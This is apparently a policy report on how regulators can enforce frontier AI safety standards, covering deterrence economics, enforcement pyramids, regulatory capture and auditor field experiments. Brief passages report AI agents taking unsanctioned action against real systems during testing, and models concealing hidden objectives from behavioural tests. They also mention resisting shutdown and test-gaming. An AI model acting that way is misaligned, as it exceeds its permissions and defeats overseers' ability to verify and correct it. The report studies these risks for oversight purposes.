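# Enforcing AI Safety Standards: What a Regulator Needs in Authority, Staff and Participation

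## What enforcing an AI safety standard involves

An AI safety standard is a written requirement for how a company tests, secures, releases or monitors an AI model. Enforcing one means finding out whether the company met the requirement and imposing a consequence if it did not. The standards in this report apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train and release these models. Governments worry that the models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and that a model might resist correction or shutdown.

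Governments have written requirements much faster than they have made them binding. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. They found 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model: one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework act. In the other jurisdictions, an enforcement body (an organisation that can find a breach of a standard and impose a consequence) would have almost nothing to enforce against a developer.

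### Four meanings of "standard"

People use the word "standard" for documents of very different force. A technical standard is a specification codified by a standards organisation. Miles Brundage, a researcher at the auditing institute AVERI, complains in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that many of these are behind paywalls and that few people read them. They can also arrive late. The EU assigned the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft technical standards for its AI Act, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports repeated delays, with backstop deadlines now in late 2027.

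A legal duty is a requirement in a statute or regulation. For example, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. A code of practice explains how to meet a duty that the law states in general terms. The EU's code for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can follow it to help show that they comply with the Act.

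A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it manages severe risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The frameworks differ. Ayobami notes in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that Meta's framework called for safeguards only once a model had every capability an attack scenario needs, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when a model had only some of them. Companies could therefore reach different decisions about whether the same model is safe to release. Anthropic's framework at the time also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards.

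A document's level of detail is a poor guide to its legal force. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) rates legal force from 1 to 5. The EU and South Korean acts would get a 5. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework would get a 2, although such guidance can describe good practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute does.

### The enforcement chain

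Suppose a law requires developers to test every frontier model for dangerous cyber abilities before release, a duty similar to ones several governments have considered. To enforce it, a regulator must complete six steps, each of which requires a legal power, a skill and the participation of someone outside the regulator.

| Step | Power | Skill | Outside participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is covered | Setting a threshold; demanding training records | Estimating computing power and capability | Chip and cloud suppliers |
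| Learning what happened | Compulsory reports; inspection | Noticing what a report leaves out | Employees, security researchers |
| Judging it | Access to the unreleased model | Hacking tests, run in safe containment | Independent evaluators |
| Proving a breach | Compelling documents and testimony | Law and statistics together | Auditors, expert witnesses |
| Ordering a remedy | Fining, requiring changes, blocking release | Predicting whether a fix will work | Firms that host the model |
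| Facing an appeal | Keeping an order in force meanwhile | Explaining technical evidence to judges | Courts, affected people |

Legislators usually decide which models a law covers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports from 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute is easy to count, but better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less of it. Ayobami therefore proposes that the regulator decide case by case between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. Disputes over such details have often delayed legislation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and foreign rules.

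The word "release" in the hypothetical duty also leaves a gap, because a developer that uses a model only inside the company never triggers the duty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside checks to cover internal use because harm can arise there as well. If a model falls outside the definition, the regulator cannot apply the other five steps to it.

A covered developer may still skip the test, so the regulator needs a way to find out. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, contrast regulators that react to complaints and incidents with those that go out and inspect. Reacting takes fewer resources because the public does much of the detecting, but it limits the regulator's attention to problems that surface and prevents little. For a testing duty that applies before release, reacting is close to useless on its own, because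 the first sign of a skipped test could be an attack. Baldwin and Black warn that inspecting only the firms that look riskiest favours familiar dangers and can miss new ones, so it needs some random inspection alongside it.

Compulsory reporting would help, but it is uncommon. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped require anyone to send the result to a named authority, and 65 percent expressly do not. A reporting duty can also fail because its scope is unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, that OpenAI did not report, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the legal duty may be part of the reason. One remedy is to make developers file their plans in advance, so that an inspector knows which test results should exist.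 ARI, a US advocacy group, illustrates its proposed regime with an invented company, Unicorn, which tells the regulator how it tests for each risk, why those tests suffice, and at what level of capability it must notify the government.

Most of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined name a kind of test but don't specify the benchmark, the threshold or what counts as failure, so a developer that runs one easy test and reports that its model passed has complied. Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow or require self-assessment, and 30 allow an independent third party to do the assessment.

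Checking the result independently requires access to the model before release and people who can safely run hacking tests on it. Running these tests safely is difficult. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs.

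A finding that the model is dangerous does not prove that the developer broke the law. If the developer ran no test, its records, or the lack of them, should be enough to prove a violation. If it ran a poor one, the enforcement body has to show statistically that a competent test would have found more. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that courts and agencies often lack mature standards for such evidence, and that developers can tune a model to pass narrow tests while it keeps the harmful ability. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites critics who think compliance with the AI Act will be difficult or even impossible to measure. Much of that criticism concerns the lack of agreed benchmarks for bias and interpretability, so it applies less to a test of whether a model can break into a network.

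The remedy has to fit the duty. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out the many remedies available under EU law: corrective action, warnings, fines, restriction, withdrawal and recall. But if a duty must be met before release, a fine after release still leaves users with access to the dangerous ability, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them. Only a power to delay or block release prevents that. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes the same point about AI in policing, where safety conditions without power over deployment are only recommendations and will be bypassed under operational pressure.

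The developer can then appeal. If the order is suspended during the appeal, the developer can release the model before the court rules. If the order stays in force and the regulator was wrong, the court cannot give back the time the developer lost to its competitors. A regulator that doubts it can defend its tests before a judge will probably issue few orders in the first place. Whatever the outcome, the regulator still has to assess whether its methods worked and modify them. *Really responsive regulation* (2007), the working-paper version of Baldwin and Black's article, counts both tasks as part of enforcement.

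### Who does what

Enforcing a standard involves four roles. The standard-setter specifies which cyber abilities count as dangerous and what makes a test adequate. The evaluator measures what the model can do, for instance by testing it on a simulated company network. The auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it claims to have run, used the version it released, and acted on the results. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based check of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so an audit may include an evaluation but is broader. The enforcement body decides whether a breach occurred and how to respond.

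One organisation could hold all four roles, and the shortage of expertise is a good reason to allow this. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* recommends combining technical knowledge and legal authority in one body, but acknowledges that such a body becomes opaque in its own way unless it works openly. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow outside advice but give government the final say over setting and enforcing standards.

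The main reason to separate the roles is to prevent financial conflicts of interest. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would bar AI companies from funding the people who define "safe" and "tested", but would let them pay for shared testing equipment. Their example is the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. Brundage and colleagues would rely on private auditors, partly because they doubt that government alone can supply the expertise. A public-interest "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

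Evaluating models can also conflict with punishing the companies that make them. The UK institute tests models that companies choose to submit. If it began issuing fines without a legal right of access, companies could stop submitting them. An evaluator that depends on goodwill is therefore poorly placed to become an enforcer, unless a legislature grants it the right of access and the power to fine together.

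### Assessing whether a body can act

Prabhakar and colleagues published their framework in August 2026 to compare national AI policies, and it turns "able to act" into something an outsider can score. Four of its items concern institutional capacity:

- whether a dedicated oversight body exists, with a clear mandate
- how independent it is, and what legal authority it holds
- whether it has enough money, staff and expertise
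- whether it has formal ways to coordinate with other agencies

Evaluators score each item from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and must cite the text that justifies the score. A body with some independence but limited or unclear powers to investigate gets a 3 on authority. A 4 requires defined powers, such as investigating and issuing fines, and a 5 adds independent rule-making and direct enforcement. A 5 on resources requires protected long-term funding and a plan to recruit and keep specialists. Separate items on enforceability cover technical feasibility, compliance monitoring, penalties and legal force.

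An organization enforcing the hypothetical duty could do well on one item and badly on another. An expert testing institute with no statutory mandate could do well on resources but badly on authority, and a ministry with broad powers but no engineers would have the opposite problem.

A gap in a regulator's capacity barely changes the framework's overall score. By default, each of the five categories counts for a fifth of the total, each of the six criteria in the relevant category for a sixth of that, and each capacity item for a quarter of its criterion, or 1/120 of the total. A country whose regulator has no staff provision, scoring 1 instead of 5 on that item, would lose about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category results, which is essential when a single item has so little effect on the total.

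The framework also scores what is on paper, and its creators say it does not estimate enforcement success. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation law, similarly found that formal powers do not by themselves indicate enforcement capacity, and proposed recording staff, funding, caseloads and published outcomes as well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers another readiness framework, which treats verification and compliance as a separate dimension from institutions.

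### Which part is harder

One view is that standards are the easy part and that governments have put off building bodies that can act on them. The best evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who found that of the eleven jurisdictions in their sample with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. They conclude that the problem outside the EU is "a gap in authority rather than in capability". On this view, the UK institute could already judge the invented cyber test but lacks the legal right to demand the model or stop the release.

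The rival view is that nobody can yet measure what the standards require. Nguyen and colleagues write that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment". They say that models max out the benchmarks, evaluators leave the uncertainty out of their results, and a system may change the week after it is certified. If they are right, even an enforcement body with every power in the table would have to guess whether a system meets the standards.

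Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compare the level of access to a model that each law or guideline's required evidence assumes (*A*) with the level that independent verifiers can routinely get (*V*). They rate both on a five-level scale that runs from observing the model's behaviour to inspecting its internals and beyond. All seven of their main cases have an "audit gap", meaning that *V* is lower than *A*. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals the objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

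Part of this gap, however, is a matter of legal power. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 percent. The experimenters had access to the model's internals. Current rules don't give independent verifiers that access, but a legislature could. Seth and Sankarapu think such methods are too immature to close the gap alone, though, so access would not be enough.

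A historical example from banking could also support either view. The Basel II rules required banks to disclose their internal risk models to regulators who, according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), lacked the technical capacity to tell whether the models worked. That could be a failure to staff the regulator or a failure of measurement.

What a regulator must check depends largely on how the duty is worded. If developers must test for dangerous cyber abilities before release, a body with access to their records can check most of that work today. Enforcing a ban on releasing models with such abilities requires establishing what the model can do. Testing can prove a breach of that ban by finding a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove compliance, since a better tester might have found one that was missed.

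## What theory says about penalties, capture and outside participants

Even if a regulator can check whether a developer follows a rule, the developer may still break it if paying the fine is cheaper than complying. Economists and legal scholars have long studied when penalties change a company's behaviour, how companies gain influence over their regulators, and whether outsiders can limit that influence. Most of this work is older than frontier AI and consists of theoretical models, which can show what conditions a penalty needs to work but not how often those conditions hold.

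### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and money. The expected utility of the offence is

*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* is the punishment in money terms, *p* is the chance of receiving it, and *U* is the value the offender places on a given income. For a developer that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, the offence is worth *Y* − *pf* on average. Write *G* for the extra income from the breach, compared with complying, and *F* for the fine. The developer complies when

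*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion would gain $250 million by skipping a required test. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, the maximum for developers under the EU's AI Act, would be $1.5 billion. That would deter the developer if the chance of being fined were above one in six, since $250 million is a sixth of $1.5 billion. A fine of $1 million, the maximum under California's frontier AI law, wouldn't deter the developer even if the fine were certain, because the developer would still gain $249 million.

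One in six is harder to reach than it sounds, because *p* is the chance of getting through the whole enforcement chain. If the regulator notices half of all skipped tests, proves its case in half of those, and wins 60 percent of the appeals, it collects a fine for only 15 percent of breaches. That is less than one in six, so skipping the test still pays.

Becker noticed that a government can achieve the same deterrence by raising *p* or by raising the fine. Raising *p* takes police, judges and equipment, whereas raising the fine costs almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and fine those few very heavily. A legal cap on fines rules this out. To deter the invented developer with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fine, the regulator would have to charge $25 billion, half the developer's turnover. Under a cap of 3 percent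 of turnover, it needs enough staff to catch far more breaches.

The cap also limits which breaches a fine can deter. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' worth. A developer that beat a competitor to market by several weeks might gain more than that, and then even a certain fine would not deter it. Taking away the gain as well as imposing the fine changes the condition to *p* > *G* / (*G* + *F*). This lowers the threshold for the $250 million breach only slightly, from one in six to one in seven. But for a $3 billion breach, which the $1.5 billion fine alone never deters, the fine plus the loss of the gain deters if the probability is above two in three. So a power to order a model off the market may deter more than a moderate increase in the maximum fine, at least where withdrawal removes the profit.

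Becker also showed that if offenders dislike risk, a percentage increase in the fine deters more than the same percentage increase in *p*, and the reverse if they like risk. In early estimates for seven US felonies, including robbery and car theft, *p* usually had the larger effect. These estimates are weak evidence about corporations, which have shareholders, lawyers and insurers.

### Harm, delay and dependence

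The condition compares the fine with the developer's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. A government could address this by letting victims sue for the harm afterwards, but this works badly when the harm exceeds everything the developer owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes parties, including firms, that can't pay in full what a court finds they owe. In a later model, Shavell (2005) finds that such parties engage in the harmful activity too often and take too little care. The model is about individuals, but Shavell expects many of its conclusions to apply to firms.

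In a hypothetical case, a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. The developer can lose no more than its $100 billion in assets, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. A $2 billion precaution that removes the risk would prevent expected harm worth five times its cost, but a developer that weighs only money would refuse to pay for it.

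This is one reason to impose rules before any harm occurs. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay, whether it would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their models than any government does, which favours liability. But they might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Both problems favour rules. In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concludes that government ought to directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both liability and regulation is generally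 best, because regulators lack knowledge of the risk, and liability is weaker when the party at fault might escape a suit or be unable to pay.

Writing the rule in advance also makes the fine much easier to set. The fine only has to exceed the developer's gain from skipping the precaution divided by the chance of being fined, so it no longer has to be on the scale of the trillion-dollar harm. But the rule has to name the right precaution, and the regulator may not know what that is.

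Delay weakens fines too. If the invented developer discounts future money at 20 percent a year and the $1.5 billion fine arrives four years after the release, it values the fine at about $720 million. The chance of a fine then has to exceed 35 percent to deter it, more than double the original threshold. Basing the fine on turnover at the time of the decision would offset some of this if the developer had grown in the meantime. Neither kind of fine helps deter a developer that expects to be either dominant or bankrupt within four years.

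The hardest problem to fix by statute is that the government may not want to punish a developer. If its ministries and armed forces run on the developer's models, suspending those models would hurt the government too, and with so few frontier developers it may have no alternative supplier. The developer can see this and will lower its estimate of *p*, whatever the law allows. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) similarly describes how very severe laws can produce very little regulation when an agency's only effective power is to withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that the agency can do it only for the most extraordinary offences, so broadcasters have little reason to believe the threat.

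### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite, a lawyer-economist and a criminologist, proposed that a regulator should have a graded series of sanctions. They drew the series as a pyramid in which the width of each layer shows how often the regulator uses that sanction. In their example, the layers from bottom to top are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company resists, and moves back down when it cooperates.

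The argument for starting gently comes partly from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled a regulator and a factory that emits sulphur, each of which can choose whether to cooperate.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Factory acts in good faith | 100 tons removed; factory pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; factory pays $4 million |
| Factory evades | 50 tons removed; factory pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; factory pays $3 million |

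In a single encounter, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. They end up in the bottom right corner, where less sulphur is removed and the factory pays more than if both had cooperated. Repeated encounters can change this if the regulator plays "tit for tat": it is flexible until the factory evades, then enforces strictly, then forgives the factory once it complies. Evading saves the factory $1 million in the current round but costs it an extra $1 million in every later round of hostility. Cooperating therefore costs the factory less overall if it gives each round more than half the weight of the one before.

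An AI regulator would meet the same few developers at every major release, which is close to the situation Scholz modelled. But a developer that expects its next model to determine who wins the market gives very little weight to later dealings with the regulator. A promise of leniency next year won't influence it much, so the regulator has to rely on the sanction it can impose now.

Ayres and Braithwaite's other reason for starting gently is that companies do not act only out of self-interest. They think most executives comply most of the time because it is the law, and that treating such people as cheats makes them resist. An inspector who starts with friendly persuasion also learns more. Braithwaite watched mine safety directors take inspectors aside and point them to problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. A safety researcher at an AI company could do the same. Persuasion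 alone would also fail, because companies that comply only when it is in their interest would exploit it.

The lower steps work only if companies believe the regulator will use the upper ones. A company that ignores a warning letter has to expect a fine, and a company that can afford the fine has to expect something worse. Otherwise it can treat the warning as the start of a negotiation. Even when compliance is cheap, stalling postpones the cost and may win concessions, so a company has a reason to stall unless doing so raises the penalty. The middle steps matter too, because a regulator that can only send a letter or shut down a company will either overreact to a moderate breach or let it go.

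The evidence for this in *Responsive Regulation* is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over banks, and drug and vehicle regulators could keep a product off the market after its maker had spent large sums developing it. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns", but they acknowledge that the data can't show whether the agencies achieved their goals. An agency that rarely uses its powers might have scared companies into complying, or it might have given up on enforcing the rules.

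Companies can also believe that the penalties at the top of the pyramid are harsher than they are. British water inspectors got companies to comply by hinting at the humiliation of prosecution, even though the courts imposed trivial fines. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last in a more litigious country such as the United States. Frontier developers have excellent lawyers and would probably find out quickly which threats were empty.

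The pyramid also depends on the regulator getting a second chance. A nursing home that serves cold food can improve after a warning, but published model weights can't be recalled. For a model release, the regulator therefore has to start near the top, with a power to block release like the Australian drug regulator's. It can still use persuasion to settle how the developer will meet the requirement. It makes sense to start with a phone call when paperwork is late or a report is incomplete.

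Some governments are too weak to escalate enforcement alone. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's short summary of the theory, suggests that poor countries facing powerful corporations escalate by bringing in a network of other actors. This approach might also suit a country that hosts no frontier developer and has little leverage over one, though its partners would need some leverage.

### How industries capture regulators

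So far we have assumed that the regulator acts in the public's interest. A captured regulator instead favours the industry it regulates over the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries normally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. His examples included occupational licensing, which keeps newcomers out of a trade. In AI, the worry is that large developers would welcome a costly licensing regime because smaller competitors couldn't afford it.

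Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that most recent complaints are about companies getting rules weakened or left unenforced, which they call "corrosive capture", rather than using rules to keep out competitors. An AI developer could plausibly want either. It might favour a licence that only a rich company can obtain and oppose inspections once it has one.

A company can capture a regulator through bribery, but also by offering its staff well-paid jobs later on, threatening them with political retaliation and lawsuits, or being their main source of information. An AI regulator would depend on developers for training records, test results and often an explanation of what the results mean. If nobody on its staff can challenge that explanation, the developer has a large influence on the regulator's decision even if it offers no bribe or job.

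Capture is even harder to detect when regulators come to share the industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without realising it. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this "cultural capture". An official who used to work at a developer, and whose friends still do, could sincerely believe that a two-month delay is a serious harm and that a small risk of misuse is tolerable. Capture is difficult to prove in such a case because the official might be right.

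Close contact with industry can also improve regulation. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences. He treats whether a close relationship serves the public as an empirical question. A regulator that refused to talk to AI developers would have trouble writing a sensible testing rule.

Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

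- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry intended the change and acted to get it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Suppose an agency drops a requirement for outside testing after meeting with developers several times. To show capture, a critic would first have to argue that outside testing is worth its cost, and second that dropping it served the developers at the public's expense. Third, the critic would need evidence that the developers pushed for the change and that this influenced the agency's decision. The agency might have dropped the rule because it couldn't find enough qualified testers. Interviews in which insiders describe company lobbying can help with the third step, but do little for the first two.

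Few historical cases meet this standard. In an 1892 letter, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the first US railroad regulator, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it is only a prediction by an interested observer. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted entry to the US airline market, the closest American case, but even there they find industry action and intent hard to prove.

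They accept that their test will miss some real capture. It will probably miss cultural capture most often, since a shared outlook leaves few documents showing intent. That is reasonable when deciding whether to accuse an existing agency, but a legislature designing a new one doesn't have to wait for proof before guarding against capture.

The right remedy depends on the degree of capture. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime, and "weak" if the regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is common. If so, finding that developers have influenced an AI regulator is a reason to repair it rather than abolish it, since abolition could give the developers more than they had asked for.

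### Giving a third party the regulator's powers

Ayres and Braithwaite recognized that their pyramid made capture more likely. In the Australian data, regulators were more cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. The same conditions encourage capture and corruption. An AI regulator would probably face all three, because there are few developers and most people with the necessary skills have worked for one.

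The usual precautions against capture are to rotate staff, have one agency cover several industries, and limit officials' discretion, but all of them make cooperation harder. Rotation would be especially harmful to an AI regulator, which may have only a few people who understand a given developer's systems.

Their alternative is "tripartism", which brings a public interest group into the relationship as a full third party with three rights. The group and its members can see all the information the regulator has. The group can take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company. It can also sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator, so it can act if the regulator does nothing. Later scholars mostly adopted the pyramid and neglected tripartism. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, argues that these scholars neglected the questions about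 regulating capitalist economies that were central to the original book.

A simple model explains why a third party makes capture more expensive. Let α be the weight that a captured regulator gives to the company's interests, from 0 to 1. Its payoff from any decision becomes

α × (company's payoff) + (1 − α) × (public's payoff)

Suppose a company has broken a rule. Punishing it is worth 2 to the public and leaves the company with 2, while ignoring the breach is worth 1 to the public and 4 to the company. If the regulator gives weight α to the company's payoff and 1 − α to the public's, punishing is worth 2 to the regulator and ignoring the breach is worth 4α + (1 − α). The regulator prefers to ignore the breach when α is above one third, so the company can avoid punishment without winning the regulator over completely.

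Now suppose lobbying the regulator up to this point costs $20 million, and five outside groups could each bring a case. If each group costs as much to win over as the regulator, the company has to spend $120 million to be safe, but its gain from the breach stays the same. If even one group refuses, the rest of the spending is useless.

Outsiders also raise the chance of a fine in Becker's condition. If a regulator would fine 10 percent of breaches like the invented $250 million one, and an outside group would independently win a fine in 10 percent of the remaining cases, the total is 19 percent, just over the one-in-six threshold. In practice, the two chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because outside experts will often miss the same breaches as the regulator's experts.

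Companies could try to capture the third party too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making its position contestable, so that rival groups could compete for the seat and members could replace their representative. The group can be self-interested. A union can fill this role for workplace safety, and an association of car rental firms might fill it for the quality of cars. For frontier AI, hospitals and banks that buy access to models could play a comparable role because they would suffer if the models failed, although they would have less reason to care about harm to people who aren't their customers.

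Workplace safety is the clearest existing case. Under reforms in most Australian states, elected worker representatives could accompany an inspector, receive the report and pursue enforcement if the inspector didn't. Joseph Rees's study of joint safety committees in the United States found that managers and workers usually agreed on practical fixes within minutes, whether or not a regulation required them. When they disagreed, managers insisted that workers show a regulation required the change, and some simply announced a decision.

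That second finding points to the most common way for tripartism to fail. Ayres and Braithwaite say it won't work where the weaker party has no base of power or information. They consider weakness, disorganisation and apathy bigger problems than excessive zeal, and want the state to fund outside groups to hire experts. A civil society group with three staff members could have the legal right to question a developer's biological risk tests but be unable to judge whether the tests were any good.

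Companies worry about overzealous outside groups, which might sue a cooperative developer because a lawsuit brings in donations. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups behave this way mainly when they are excluded and have no information, because attacking is then the best they can do. The evidence is thin on both sides. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement across 34 US states was less effective where labour was more involved, but he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and workers may complain more because enforcement is bad.

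*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. *Empowering Stakeholders* accepts experiments with collaboration, but only at individual facilities, and only if the people involved form a community with some common interests and their representatives answer to them. A mine or a nursing home can meet these conditions, but the people a frontier model might harm are scattered across the world, mostly don't know each other, and have never elected anyone to speak for them.

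Secrecy creates a further difficulty for AI. Ayres and Braithwaite want every member of the group to see what the regulator sees, so that members can notice if their representative has been captured. But test results may describe how to attack a computer network or make a pathogen, and publishing them to thousands of members would create the danger that the tests were meant to prevent. A government could give access to one representative with a security clearance, but the members would then have to trust that person's account, just as they had to trust the regulator's. The government could reduce this problem by disclosing that a test took place, who ran it and whether the developer acted on the result, which in most cases would not help an attacker.

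### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The regulators would do more than the auditors described earlier, since they would design the detailed requirements as well as check compliance. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public.

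Private regulators would address a weakness of tripartism, which is that outside groups depend on donations or state funding to pay their experts. A private regulator would collect fees from wealthy clients and could offer competitive salaries.

The fees also lead to the main objection, which is that a developer will choose the most lenient regulator. Carpenter and Moss describe banks doing this with public agencies, choosing their markets or legal form to get the least rigorous supervisor. The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse, because a private regulator with four clients would lose a quarter of its business, perhaps more, if one left after a strict decision.

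The reply is that the government would oversee the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the required outcomes, so a lenient regulator would risk losing its business. Developers could still choose their regulator, but only from those that met the government's standard.

Whether this works depends on how often failures occur. A government can compare the crash rates of the cars that each regulator oversees and soon find the lax regulator. Catastrophes are rarer, so they reveal much less about a regulator's quality. Suppose a careful regulator approves models that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, and a careless one approves models that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. After twenty releases, the careful regulator has a 98 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has an 82 percent chance. A government that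 judged them by results would usually see no difference until a disaster had already happened.

The government would have to examine the private regulators' methods instead, for example by retesting a sample of the models they had approved or planting a model with a known fault to see which of them caught it. This would take fewer specialists than testing every model, so the market could still save the government some effort. But the government would need people good enough to find what the private regulators had missed, the legal right to test the models, and the willingness to close down a regulator that a powerful developer preferred.

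## Field experiments on inspectors and auditors

Economists have tested whether companies pick lenient auditors when they are free to choose, though they studied factories rather than AI companies. In a field experiment, researchers change a rule for randomly chosen companies and keep the old rule for the others. Because the two groups differ only by chance, a large difference between them afterwards is probably due to the new rule. The most relevant results come from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat and workplace safety inspections in the United States.

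### Letting plants choose their auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. For each audit, a private auditor visited the plant three times, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the auditor, though the system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

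In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test an alternative. Before they started, regulators, auditors and plants all told them that the audits were unreliable. Plants also paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

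The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the testing.
- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
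- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy: 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the engineers also remeasured a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant passes without its reading looking suspiciously low.

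| Particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The engineers' readings did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent.

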